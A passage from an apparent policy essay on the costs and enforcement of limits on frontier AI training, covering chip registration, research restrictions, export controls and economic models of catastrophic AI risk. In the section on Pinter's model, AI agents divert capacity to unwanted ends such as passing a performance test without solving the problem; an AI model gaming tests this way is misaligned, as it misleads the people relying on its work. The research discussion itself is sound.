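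An American limit would not bind developers in other countries. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026, and several of the leading open developers are Chinese. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted, because it would have fewer new models and methods to copy. Once a free open-weight model matched the paused American ones, any cloud company could run it, and competition would push the price of a token towards the cost of serving it. American developers would lose their margins, but their customers would pay less, so the developers' losses would overstate the loss to the economy. Companies that only use AI might hardly suffer in that first year.

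The reply to the objection is therefore strong when applied to users and to a short or worldwide limit, but much weaker when applied to developers and to a country that relies on their lead. It also barely addresses the value of models that nobody has built yet, which could exceed all the value still to be gained from existing ones.

### Where training and use overlap

Any rule that limits training but not deployment must distinguish using a model from improving it. Reinforcement learning involves both, because the model generates attempts at each task, which is inference, and then learns from some of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If a developer generates ten attempts for each one the model learns from, inference takes about 20 operations per parameter for every six used for learning, or about 77% of the training run's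 computation.

An inspector who saw only what the chips were doing could mistake most of that run for ordinary service. The AI Futures Project therefore counts only inference for outside customers towards its floor. A developer could still arrange for another company to buy inference, run the model on thousands of tasks, grade the results and sell them back as training data. To prevent this, the group would forbid developers from buying AI-generated data from anyone, and from training on customers' data or records of their use of the model.

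These two bans extend the rule well beyond frontier training. A small company that sells AI-written exercises to developers would lose its main market, although it trains nothing itself. A coding product would remain legal to deploy, but it would improve more slowly because its developer could no longer train on which suggestions programmers accept and which they delete.

A model can become more capable without further training by using more tokens to work through a problem before it answers. Epoch AI reports that, in OpenAI's published results for its o1 model, about a hundred times more inference raised the score on a difficult mathematics contest from around 20% to around 80%. A hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from around 33% to around 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would have taken 10,000 times more training, although Epoch AI suspects that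 training may be more effective than this comparison implies.

For the developer in the example, using 2.3 times as much inference per problem would add about 11 percentage points if the same slope held. The gain would differ on other tasks and shrink as scores approached 100%. But a customer with a large budget could buy far more than 2.3 times as much reasoning for one important problem. This would benefit users, including any who wanted help with an attack. Because capability could still rise in this way, a freeze on training preserves more economic value than a freeze on capability would, but gives less protection.

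Distillation complicates a pause that limits training but leaves deployment free. A developer may distil its own large model into a small one to serve customers more cheaply. This doesn't improve on the best ability available, but a full pause would forbid it and so remove one source of the falling prices that make existing models more valuable. A pause that pushed developers to sell all their inference would also put more tokens from the strongest existing models on the market, and a foreign rival could buy some of them to train its own model. As the AI Futures Project points out, rivals would have no newer American models to copy, but they could still copy the old ones more thoroughly.

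A full pause on training would also make it harder to fix weaknesses in a model's safeguards, which developers often do by training the model further. A weakness of that sort set off the government's order against Anthropic in June 2026. During a full pause, a developer could block suspicious requests or withdraw the model, but it would have no compute to retrain it. The group would like to allow safety work during a pause but admits that this is complicated. Officials would have to approve such repairs one at a time, often within days, while customers waited.

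## How enforcing a training limit spreads to chips, research and robots

A government can enforce a training limit on a few American companies by sending auditors into their offices. Rival governments will not trust each other's auditors, so a treaty between them has to rest on things each can check for itself. Most proposals choose chips, which officials must locate before they can check what the chips are doing. As algorithms improve, developers can train dangerous models in smaller data centres, so inspecting only the largest ones covers less of the danger each year.

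*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a pause on training that depends on hardware that enforces the limit, a system for tracking chips and their buyers, and laws such as export controls and production quotas. It predicts that the pause would collapse if any of the three were missing. The limit covers a few large training runs, but the tracking and the quotas apply to everyone who makes, sells or owns the chips.

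### Chips in declared data centres

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. To enforce this, it would require any connected group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a data centre that its government had declared and that inspectors could visit. Governments would have 120 days to find and gather these clusters. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. But a company with three eight-chip servers, together worth about $750,000 at 2025 prices, in one building might have to send them to a larger site and use them remotely.

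Scher and colleagues don't consider this too burdensome, because cloud customers already work that way. That is fair for most offices, but it would be harder for a hospital that keeps patient records on its own premises, or a laboratory whose instruments send data directly to nearby computers.

The draft lists every supercomputer as a covered cluster, including those at university centres that model the weather and have never trained a language model. Inspectors could slow a cluster's chips or the connections between them to prevent large training runs, and owners would have to switch off any AI hardware that inspectors could not verify. Many scientific simulations depend on fast connections, while a company that runs a finished chatbot would lose little from slower ones. But the draft allows different checks for clusters that are unlikely to run AI.

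Under the treaty, a factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China could together cap the world's annual output of AI chips at enough to replace old ones and allow modest growth. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, would need both governments to approve each sale, even to a treaty member.

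The treaty's widest rule would bar members from selling non-members any chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, even one unrelated to AI, unless the treaty's technical body authorised the sale. That covers the main processors in modern phones and laptops. Scher and colleagues present access to chips as an incentive to join, but a country that imports its electronics would have little choice but to join, even if nobody there had ever attempted a training run that the treaty forbids.

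### Research that makes training cheaper

If research continued freely, the 16-chip limit would soon be too loose. At the threefold annual efficiency gain that Scher and colleagues assume, about five H100s would be as useful after one year as 16 were at the start, and a single H100 would be enough after two and a half years. At Ho's tenfold rate, a single H100 would be enough after 14 months. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

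Inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they propose restricting research instead. The restrictions cover work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work on better AI chips and ways of making them. Officials would allow some of this research under monitoring and ban the rest, including funding, publishing or teaching it. Researchers could still work freely on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate models.

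The number of people affected depends on which work officials restrict. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, 70,000 people who attend the leading AI conferences and roughly a million employees of relevant hardware companies. Governments might interview researchers and track their jobs, and the United States and China could place auditors inside some organisations. A university could keep teaching students to apply AI to medicine but might have to drop its courses and grants on new training methods.

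Scher and colleagues hope for negligible collateral damage outside AI. Their ban on better AI chips makes that unlikely, because better chips help make existing models cheaper to run. The draft treaty's commentary would also restrict better inference algorithms. The treaty would therefore delay cheaper AI services even for companies that never train a model, losing some of the value that a limit on training alone would preserve.

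| Group | Chip rules | Research rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Inspectors on site and possible limits on how chips run | No new generations of AI chips to buy |
| Chip designers and manufacturers | Monitored factories and a possible cap on output | No free hand to develop faster or more efficient AI chips |
| Companies with small clusters | May have to move their chips and use them remotely | Free to develop specific applications |
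| Universities | Must declare supercomputers and admit inspectors | Lose some research and teaching on training methods |
| Consumers | Few own enough chips to notice | AI services get cheaper more slowly |

### A plan that reaches robots

The MIRI draft would hold general-purpose AI near its present level, perhaps for decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, would let it improve under supervision. It is a story about what the group thinks governments should do, in which the United States and China make a deal around 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group gives something like this a 5% to 20% chance, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), a podcast interview with its head, Daniel Kokotajlo.

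The deal begins with a temporary halt to training. AI then advances in steps until the mid-2030s, when it outperforms top human experts and governments pause development again. Developers must publish how they train their models, so competitors would soon use any better method a company found, and companies would have less reason to race. This keeps more researchers in work than MIRI's ban on publishing, but the leading developers lose the trade secrets that set them apart.

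The plan covers robots because they could build chip factories. If the deal broke down, a country with a large robot workforce could expand its computing power much faster than anyone can today. The plan therefore confines AI-enabled industry to special economic zones, monitored like the data centres, and limits growth in robots and compute to fourfold a year. Companies trade permits within that limit. In 2032 the American limit is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100 equivalents of compute, more than 3,000 times the capacity of the largest data centre known in November 2026. Demand is so high that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

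If each of the 80 million robots needed a $200,000 permit, the permits would be worth $16 trillion, more than twice what the US federal government now spends in a year. The proceeds help fund a citizens' dividend of $45,000 in 2032, which would cost about $15 trillion if every American received it. By then, a deal to control AI development would support much of the country's income.

The group still expects American output to grow by more than 80% a year from about 2033 to 2039. Seven years at 80% would make an economy about 60 times as large. Rodriguez and Cox describe the permits as a way to hold growth to one doubling a year. They add that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. The permits slow growth only relative to the even faster growth the group expects without them.

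Investors in new data centres would also risk losing them. Kokotajlo wants governments to destroy the data centres built after the deal if the deal breaks down, so that nobody resumes the race with far more compute than before. An investor who put the chance of such destruction at 5% a year would want roughly five extra percentage points of annual return.

### Does this govern a whole economy?

The group behind the plan expects nearly all business to come to depend on AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, argues that governments could read almost anything a company asked an AI to do, because they would have physical access to almost all inference. The plan does allow services that keep no record of requests, but only on 100,000 H100 equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could offer partial protection, and 100 billion would offer none. Only about a millionth of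 the computing capacity would therefore give full privacy, and a law firm or a drug company would have to do most of its AI work on the rest.

The critic also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In the story, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 a promising way for AI to learn on the job. The method could be worth a great deal, but American regulators think it is dangerous. The two countries' leaders threaten and yell at each other until both agree to ban it. Without an agreement, each could have crippled the other's economy by disabling its compute. A state that signed would give up a great deal of sovereignty without getting the predictability that hard law is supposed to provide in return.

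Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work with much more private inference and without its ban on new open-weight models. He accepts that governments might adopt the controls and drop the privacy rules, but thinks rival plans have the same risk. He also thinks even unstructured bargaining would be better than the current situation.

Scott Alexander, who worked on the plan, defends its chip rules in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares them to the rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections but hardly affect anyone else. He guesses that the chip rules would raise AI chip prices by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. Rodriguez and Cox put the verification equipment at 0.1% to 1% of the cost of a new data centre.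 Phones and laptops would be exempt at first, because training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all those in the world. Alexander does consider the ban on new open-weight models, which would begin after 2030, a real loss of freedom.

Alexander's case is convincing for registration and inspection, which add only the cost of paperwork and equipment. A cap also makes goods scarce, so their price depends on how much buyers will pay. If a robot cost $20,000 to build, a $200,000 permit would make it eleven times as expensive. His figure of a few per cent does not include price increases from scarcity.

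Supporters can answer that the caps would matter only if AI transformed industry. This is a good answer for robots, since hardly any established industry quadruples its output every year and the limit would otherwise restrict nobody. It is weaker for consumer electronics, because Alexander expects ordinary growth to roughly double production of consumer hardware by the mid-2030s. The plan suggests permits, redesigned chips or both if production seemed likely to reach about that level. He thinks manufacturers would probably make permits unnecessary by redesigning their chips to be incapable of training AI.

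### Duration and certainty

A training limit affects more of the economy the longer it must last and the surer governments must be that nobody is breaking it. A pause of a few months could rely mainly on auditors at the known developers, because a new chip factory takes years to build and algorithms would have little time to improve. Over several years, governments would also have to track chip production and slow down research. Over decades, they would have to consider consumer hardware, and also robots if these could build factories on their own.

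The more certain enforcers need to be that they have found every chip, the more small owners they must cover and the more enforcement costs per chip, because the last few chips are the hardest to find. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. A treaty that tolerated the remaining 1% could leave small owners alone. Scher and colleagues reject this because they think one violation anywhere could be fatal and that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If the world had 20 million H100s, 1% would be 200,000, enough in principle to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find data centres with 100,000 chips easily and those with 10,000 fairly easily, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think clusters below 100 could be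 quite difficult to find.

Better monitoring can also allow lighter rules. Scher and colleagues considered halting chip production or destroying existing chips, but rejected both because inspection would let people keep the benefits of the chips. They cite an estimate that secure devices for checking chips remotely would take two to five years to develop. With those devices, a hospital or university might keep its cluster on site. Until then, governments that want near-certainty about compliance have to gather the chips in one place or switch them off.

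## What slowing frontier training would cost and what it might buy

The largest cost of a training limit would probably be the models that nobody builds and the investment that firms cancel as a result, rather than the money spent on inspectors and chip registers. Nobody appears to have estimated that cost directly. Economists have modelled parts of the problem, including how much risk faster growth could justify and how much a country loses by slowing down alone.

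### From the next model to the wider economy

A developer orders computing power long before it knows what its next model will earn. If a limit forbids that model or delays it by a year, the developer expects less revenue and orders less computing power. The cloud companies that rent it chips then build fewer data centres, and chip makers, power companies and builders lose orders. A cloud company that borrowed to build a data centre repays the loan from what developers pay it, so its lenders also depend on what the next model earns.

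Orders for new chips and data centres can collapse even if all the existing ones stay in use. Economists call this effect the accelerator. Suppose the industry owns $1 trillion of chips and data centres, replaces a fifth of them each year, and plans to double the total this year. It has to spend $1.2 trillion. If a limit leads it to plan for 50% growth instead, it spends $700 billion, or 42% less. If it plans for no growth, it spends $200 billion, and its suppliers lose five sixths of their orders.

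Investment adds to economic growth only when it rises from one year to the next. Suppose AI investment in a $30 trillion economy rises from $500 billion to $700 billion. That adds about 0.7 percentage points to growth, or half that if firms import half of the extra equipment. If investment then stays at $700 billion, it adds nothing to the following year's growth, and if it falls back to $500 billion, it subtracts as much as it had added. National statisticians record AI spending under computers, software and buildings, so estimates of its actual contribution depend on how much of each category analysts attribute to AI.

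Share prices would react before any of this happened, because they reflect profits that investors expect many years ahead. A common rule of thumb gives

share price = next year's profit ÷ (required return − expected growth of profit).

If investors require 10% a year and expect profits to grow by 6%, they pay 25 times next year's profit for a company's shares. If a limit lowers expected growth to 4%, they pay about 17 times, and the price falls by a third even though next year's profit is the same. Shareholders who feel poorer may spend less, and companies that planned to finance data centres by selling shares would raise less money.

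Anthropic has already bet on growth by committing to spend $475 billion on cloud services. That is about 44 times what its own customers have committed to buy from it, and about twelve years of spending at its third-quarter rate. It owes much of that money whether or not training is capped, so a cap would hurt its shareholders first. Its suppliers would suffer later, when new orders stopped or if Anthropic could not pay.

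The economy would lose less than the value of the cancelled investment if other industries hired the builders and used the electricity. A central bank could help by cutting interest rates. But if borrowers defaulted on many data centre loans at once, banks might lend less to everyone, and the loss could exceed the cancelled investment.

### How much of the spending depends on better models

A limit on training leaves current demand in place. If Anthropic split its compute spending in the third quarter the same way it did in the first half of the year, it spent about $7 billion that quarter on research, training and internal use.

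A cap would not eliminate all of that spending. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity, so the company could move research chips to customers. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that if its needs change, it may be left with infrastructure that doesn't suit them well.

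Spending is easier to classify by what has to happen for it to pay off.

| Spending | Pays off if | Likely effect of a lasting cap |
|---|---|---|
| Running existing models for present customers | Customers keep using them | Small |
| Capacity for wider use of existing models | More organisations adopt them | New orders fall at first, while former research chips meet the demand |
| Research and training | A better model follows | Large |
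| Data centres for uses that need better models | Models keep improving | Large, with losses for owners and lenders |

One data centre can serve all four purposes, so it is hard to separate them in company accounts. A short cap might hardly affect the last purpose, because a building planned for 2028 would still be useful if training resumed in 2027.

### How much risk growth could justify

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), which he first circulated as a working paper in 2023, the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs the growth that AI could bring against a risk of human extinction. In his model, a society decides how many years, T, to use advanced AI. Each year raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a risk δ of ending the world, so humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). The society should continue until

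v(c) = g ÷ δ, where v(c) = u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c).

Here c is consumption per person, u(c) is the wellbeing it brings, and u′(c) is the wellbeing that a little more consumption would add. The ratio v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and annual consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6 today.

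If AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, g ÷ δ is 10, so the society should use AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, Jones's measure of how quickly extra consumption loses value.

- At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. With today's consumption set at 1, v = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen about 55-fold. At 10% a year this takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.
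- At γ = 2, extra consumption loses value much faster and v = 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a total risk of 4%.
- At γ = 3, the society should stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, g ÷ δ is 5. That is below today's v, so the society should not use the AI at all, whichever of the three values of γ is right.

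The difference between γ = 1 and γ = 2 is so large because wellbeing has an upper limit at γ = 2. On the scale that puts life today at 6, that limit is 7. Unlimited wealth would therefore raise wellbeing by at most a sixth, while extinction would eliminate both today's wellbeing and any gain.

Longer lives are the main exception, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption. In slides from November, Jones (2025) calculates that even at γ = 3 people would accept a 25% risk of extinction if AI halved death rates. A training limit would therefore do far more harm if it delayed medical progress than if it delayed only higher incomes. This makes the exemption for medical technology in MIRI's draft treaty more important than medical technology's small share of AI spending suggests.

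In Jones's equation, a slowdown helps only if it lowers the risk that comes with each step of progress. A rule that halves both growth and annual risk leaves their ratio, g ÷ δ, unchanged, so the society should accept the same total risk, spread over twice as many years. If safety research cut the annual risk from 2% to 1% without affecting growth, the right choice at γ = 1 would change from no AI to 40 years of it.

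Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out another problem, with γ. Economists use γ to describe how willing one person is to have more consumption at one time and less at another. Jones assumes it also describes how willing humanity is to risk extinction, and there is no strong reason to think it does. His model also implies that people with low incomes should accept more risk, because extra consumption is worth more to them. A poor country might therefore reasonably object to a global limit that suits a rich one.

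In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones estimates the value of reducing that risk. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If that risk is spread over two decades, the United States could justify spending 5% of GDP a year to remove it, provided the spending worked. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even without counting any benefit to future generations. For comparison, Jones estimates that the country in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

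These figures offer a rough test for a training limit. A limit that cost 1% of GDP a year for 20 years would cost about a fifth of one year's GDP in total, ignoring growth and discounting, so it would have to reduce the risk of death by about 0.2 percentage points to be worth it. A limit that slowed growth would cost more with each passing year. If it lowered annual growth from 3% to 2% for 20 years, the economy would end up 18% smaller than without the limit.

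### Whether a delay lowers the risk

Jones takes the annual risk as given. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how delay changes it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes two dangers. Having a capable model in use is dangerous for as long as it is in use, and training a more capable one is dangerous however slowly the developer does it. Safety research reduces both, and what researchers learn early protects every later model. A short pause lowers the total risk if

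m × A > w,

where m is the protection that a month of safety research adds, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of spending another month with the present model.

Gan takes his figures from the AI Futures Project's illustration of an 18-month transition with a 75% risk of catastrophe. On his scale, that risk corresponds to a total danger of 1.386. At the start, m is 0.086 and w is only 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.117 of danger. The benefit shrinks as development proceeds. From about month 16, a pause raises the risk, because the model in use is already dangerous and little training remains for a pause to make safer. A pause that gives all compute to customers, the AI Futures Project's simplest option, stops helping about a month earlier because it leaves no compute for safety research.

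If safety research achieved nothing, some of the proposed limits would raise the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, the floors on compute for customers and safety research would raise it by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that researchers use only older models would raise it by 16.8 points, although Gan assumes a wait of 21 months rather than the nine months proposed. Under both rules, developers would spend more time with dangerous models without learning how to make them safer. An early 12-month pause would still lower the risk by nearly 5 points, because a developer that resumes with more chips passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster. But Gan assumes that the danger of training does not grow disproportionately with its speed. If it does, the pause could also raise the risk.

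Customers would bear part of the cost. In the cheapest policy Gan finds that meets both a monthly ceiling on risk and a 12-month limit on delay, the developer spends 7.5 months on safety research alone, then follows its original path 7.5 months behind schedule. The policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. It costs customers about half the value of their AI services over two years but only 4.1% over five, because Gan expects five years of services to be worth nearly fourteen times as much as two years.

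A government could also get more safety research without slowing development, by taking the compute from customers. In his paper on compute allocation, Gan estimates that customers could give up services worth about two months of the 18, mostly early on, and that this would reduce the risk from 75% to 51% without delaying any model. Whether customers lose less this way or by slowing research depends on how the developer divides its compute. Slowing research delays both better models and the chips that research would eventually release to customers. But a developer that uses more than about 64% of its compute for research can give some up with little delay, so customers lose less if the compute comes from research. Anthropic's accounts suggest a share above that, which would favour slowing research.

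The weakest part of these calculations is m, because nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan chose a value that reproduces the AI Futures Project's guess that a ceiling on risk would reduce the 75% to about 40%, so his results depend on that guess and cannot support it. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy can satisfy both the ceiling and the 12-month limit.

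### When less AI capacity makes people better off

Gan's models concern the development of new systems. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), of the Bank for International Settlements, studies the computing capacity on which firms run AI agents. In his model, an agent may divert some of its capacity to something its owner did not want, such as passing a performance test without solving the underlying problem. A loss that hits every firm becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more capacity.

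Competition partly restrains diversion. When agents do less useful work, firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful AI work becomes more profitable. Agents in the model care partly about profit, so they divert less. But each firm ignores how its investment affects wages and the shared risk. With one industry, and under certain conditions, firms therefore buy too much AI capacity, and a small coordinated cut would make people better off.

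With two industries the result can reverse. In Pinter's example, one industry makes software and the other makes devices. If device makers add AI capacity, they produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Useful work then becomes more rewarding for agents at software firms, and diversion falls there by more than it rises at device makers. Whether a small tax on capacity raises or lowers welfare depends on which industry is taxed.

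In the one-industry version of Pinter's model, a limit that moved chips from training to inference would increase the capacity that agents control, and firms already have too much of it. The limit might still be worthwhile because it would delay more capable agents, a benefit the model does not include. Nobody knows how strongly real agents are drawn to diversion. In an exercise he presents as exploratory, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied little diversion and little added risk.

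### Slowing alone and slowing together

A developer that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers competing for a single commercial prize. A catastrophe at any of them destroys all three, so each counts only a third of the danger it creates. A developer accepts another month of delay only if that removes at least this much danger:

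N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Gan sets the number of developers, N, at 3 and the monthly rate at which they discount future profit, r, at 0.25%. κ, which measures how much a month's lead improves the chance of winning, is 0.075, and π, the prize's share of the industry's value, is 0.5. These values give about 8.3% a month. A rule that binds all three developers needs to remove only r, or 0.25%, because none of them gains on the others. Competition accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the difference.

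Competing developers finish in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximises their joint value, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 6%. If a common rule could delay them by at most a year, the risk would still be 47%. If one developer alone adopted the strictest pace, its rivals would slow down only part of the way and the risk would fall to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction from the common rule. That developer would also be less likely to win the prize, which would be as large as before. By Gan's formula, falling a year behind two evenly matched rivals cuts a developer's chance of winning from 33% to about 17%.

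Gan chose κ so that the developers would race exactly as fast as he had assumed, so the model is not evidence that competition is that strong. Under the best common rule, only 0.06% of compute goes to improving capability, which is close to a complete halt. The harm from such a rule looks small partly because the model leaves out customers and so doesn't count the services they would miss. If full-speed development carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, a common rule would reduce the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69, and there would be much less reason to accept the same delay.

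Similarly, what a country loses by pausing depends on whether its rivals pause too. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a leading country with a rival six months behind. He adopts the AI Futures Project's estimate that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted alone, which in his model implies that the rival initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If both countries paused, the gap between them would stay the same and they would mainly lose time.

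| What the two countries do | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger everywhere | Risk if each country's danger lasts until it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The results depend heavily on whether the first country to finish can also make the other's AI safe. Gan's standard case assumes it can, which is very optimistic. Even under that assumption, some domestic rules backfire when a rival is racing. A monthly ceiling on risk raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader when its models are most capable and lets the less careful rival catch up. A floor that spreads the delay more evenly reduces the risk to 41%.

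A joint pause also becomes harder to maintain over time. If both countries keep adding chips, a secret programme in the lagging country needs 12 months to catch up when it starts at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months when it starts after a year and 5.7 after two years. The countries therefore need increasingly intensive monitoring, which in Gan's main example costs more than cooperation is worth after about 19 months. The agreement could last at least 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but could not start at all if it cost twice as much. This strengthens the case for MIRI's cap on chip production, since slower growth in computing power would leave more time to respond, although the cap would also deepen the fall in investment.

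The dates are much less certain than the mechanism. Gan writes that his figures for how much each country values survival and strategic control are not based on evidence. When he replaced the milder risks in his example with those from the AI Futures Project's scenario, countries could sustain an agreement only between months 6 and 10. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would prefer to let a cheating rival get ahead, so its threat to resume racing would not be credible.

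### How the cost depends on duration

If all countries delay AI together, most of its benefits still arrive, but later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a one-year delay reduces the present value of those benefits by 3%, a five-year delay by 14% and a twenty-year delay by 45%.

Jones's measures of wellbeing make it possible to compare this loss with a reduction in risk. Suppose that developing advanced AI now carries a 10% risk of extinction and otherwise raises consumption at once. While people wait, their wellbeing stays at today's level of 6. A delay of d years is worthwhile if

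6 × (1 − e^(−rd)) + (1 − P₁) × e^(−rd) × U ≥ (1 − P₀) × U,

where r is the discount rate, U is wellbeing with advanced AI, P₀ is the risk without a delay and P₁ is the risk after one. The table shows how far the 10% risk would have to fall.

| Length of joint delay | γ = 1, consumption rises 55-fold (U = 10) | γ = 2, consumption rises without limit (U = 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | to 9.1% | to 9.9% |
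| 5 years | to 5.1% | to 9.3% |
| 20 years | No reduction is enough | to 6.5% |

A one-year delay is easy to justify in either case. A twenty-year delay is worthwhile only if people value extra consumption much less as they grow richer, or if the initial risk is well above 10%. The calculation understates the harm of delay by ignoring people who would die before AI could have saved them, and overstates it by ignoring ordinary growth during the wait.

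Investors have to guess how long a limit will last, so the way it ends affects its cost from the first day. Finke surveyed arms control, nuclear and environmental treaties and found none that sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly explain how a single state may leave. He also compares several ways of ending or relaxing an AI limit.

A limit that lasts for a fixed period is the easiest kind to verify. It also costs investors the least, because someone who starts a data centre today knows whether training will be legal when it opens. But if developers are confident that governments will not renew the limit, they can spend the period preparing for a burst of training when it ends, which reduces both the limit's cost and the protection it provides.

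Governments could instead tie the end of the limit to progress in safety, for example by asking an expert council whether the risk has fallen far enough. This would follow the danger more closely, but nobody could predict when the limit would end. If investors think the limit has a 20% chance of ending each year, they will expect to wait five years on average. Chips might last about that long, so few investors would buy them in advance for training. Companies would also have a strong incentive to meet the condition without making AI safer, while others might try to keep the limit after it had become unnecessary.

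Finke recommends combining the two. The limit would run for a fixed period. After that, an organisation set up at the start would specify the conditions for safe development. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, such as when a country outside the agreement was about to catch up. He suggests four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long.

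A notice period gives companies and other governments time to adjust, but it also delays the response to cheating if a state must wait before it can resume training. In Gan's main example, a two-month delay between discovering a secret programme and resuming training shortens the time countries can sustain the agreement from about 19 months to 11. A four-month delay would shorten it further, unless the treaty let states respond to a proven violation at once.

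## US chip export controls: security measure or industrial containment

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which AI chips companies may send to China. These export controls are the most important attempt so far by one state to hold back another's AI development. American officials justify them on military grounds, while Chinese officials call them an attempt to suppress a competitor. The restrictions also matter for any future training limit, because most treaty proposals would rely on the same control over the chip supply.

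### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security lists which chips, machines and software need an export licence, and for which destinations and uses. Officials review some applications case by case and others with a presumption of refusal.

The limits on chips use a score called total processing performance:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number.

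Nvidia's H100, at 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, scores about 15,800. The first rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, which computed as fast as the H100 but had slower connections. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the connection test. It also began to consider a chip's score per square millimetre, which made it harder to get around the limit with many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,370, just under the 2,400 that would have required a licence.

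The H20 is poor at training, but its fast memory makes it good at running finished models. Until the US government stopped its sale in April 2025, the controls worked a little like a rule that limits training but not deployment.

The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, because a country that cannot buy chips can try to make them. Since 2022 American suppliers have needed a licence to equip Chinese factories that make advanced processors, and American citizens have needed one to help run them. The Netherlands and Japan, which supply most of the other essential machines, added restrictions in 2023. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China.

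Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, where American export law would not normally apply. The foreign direct product rule extends that law to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, and every leading chip factory uses some. The US government can therefore control a Taiwanese company's sales to China without a treaty.

### From the first rule to the remote-access rule

| Date | Change |
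|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limits on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits that cover the H800 |
| December 2024 | New limits on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and on more equipment |
| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| April and May 2025 | The Trump administration stops H20 sales, then announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
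| July and August 2025 | It allows H20 sales again, and Nvidia and AMD agree to hand over 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | It opens the way for sales of the stronger H200, with 25% going to the government |
| November 2026 | A new rule covers remote access, adds five countries and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule |

The H200 scores nearly seven times as high as the H20. Because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the government arranged to collect its 25% as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States for testing. The January 2026 rule let officials approve such sales case by case and capped a seller's shipments to China at half of what it supplied to American customers. Officials could still refuse any sale, and Chinese companies also needed their own government's consent to buy.

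Even with these controls, Chinese companies could legally use advanced chips by renting them in other countries (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling such access. It also faces scrutiny over alleged transfers of the chips themselves and has announced an internal investigation (PBS News, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe*).

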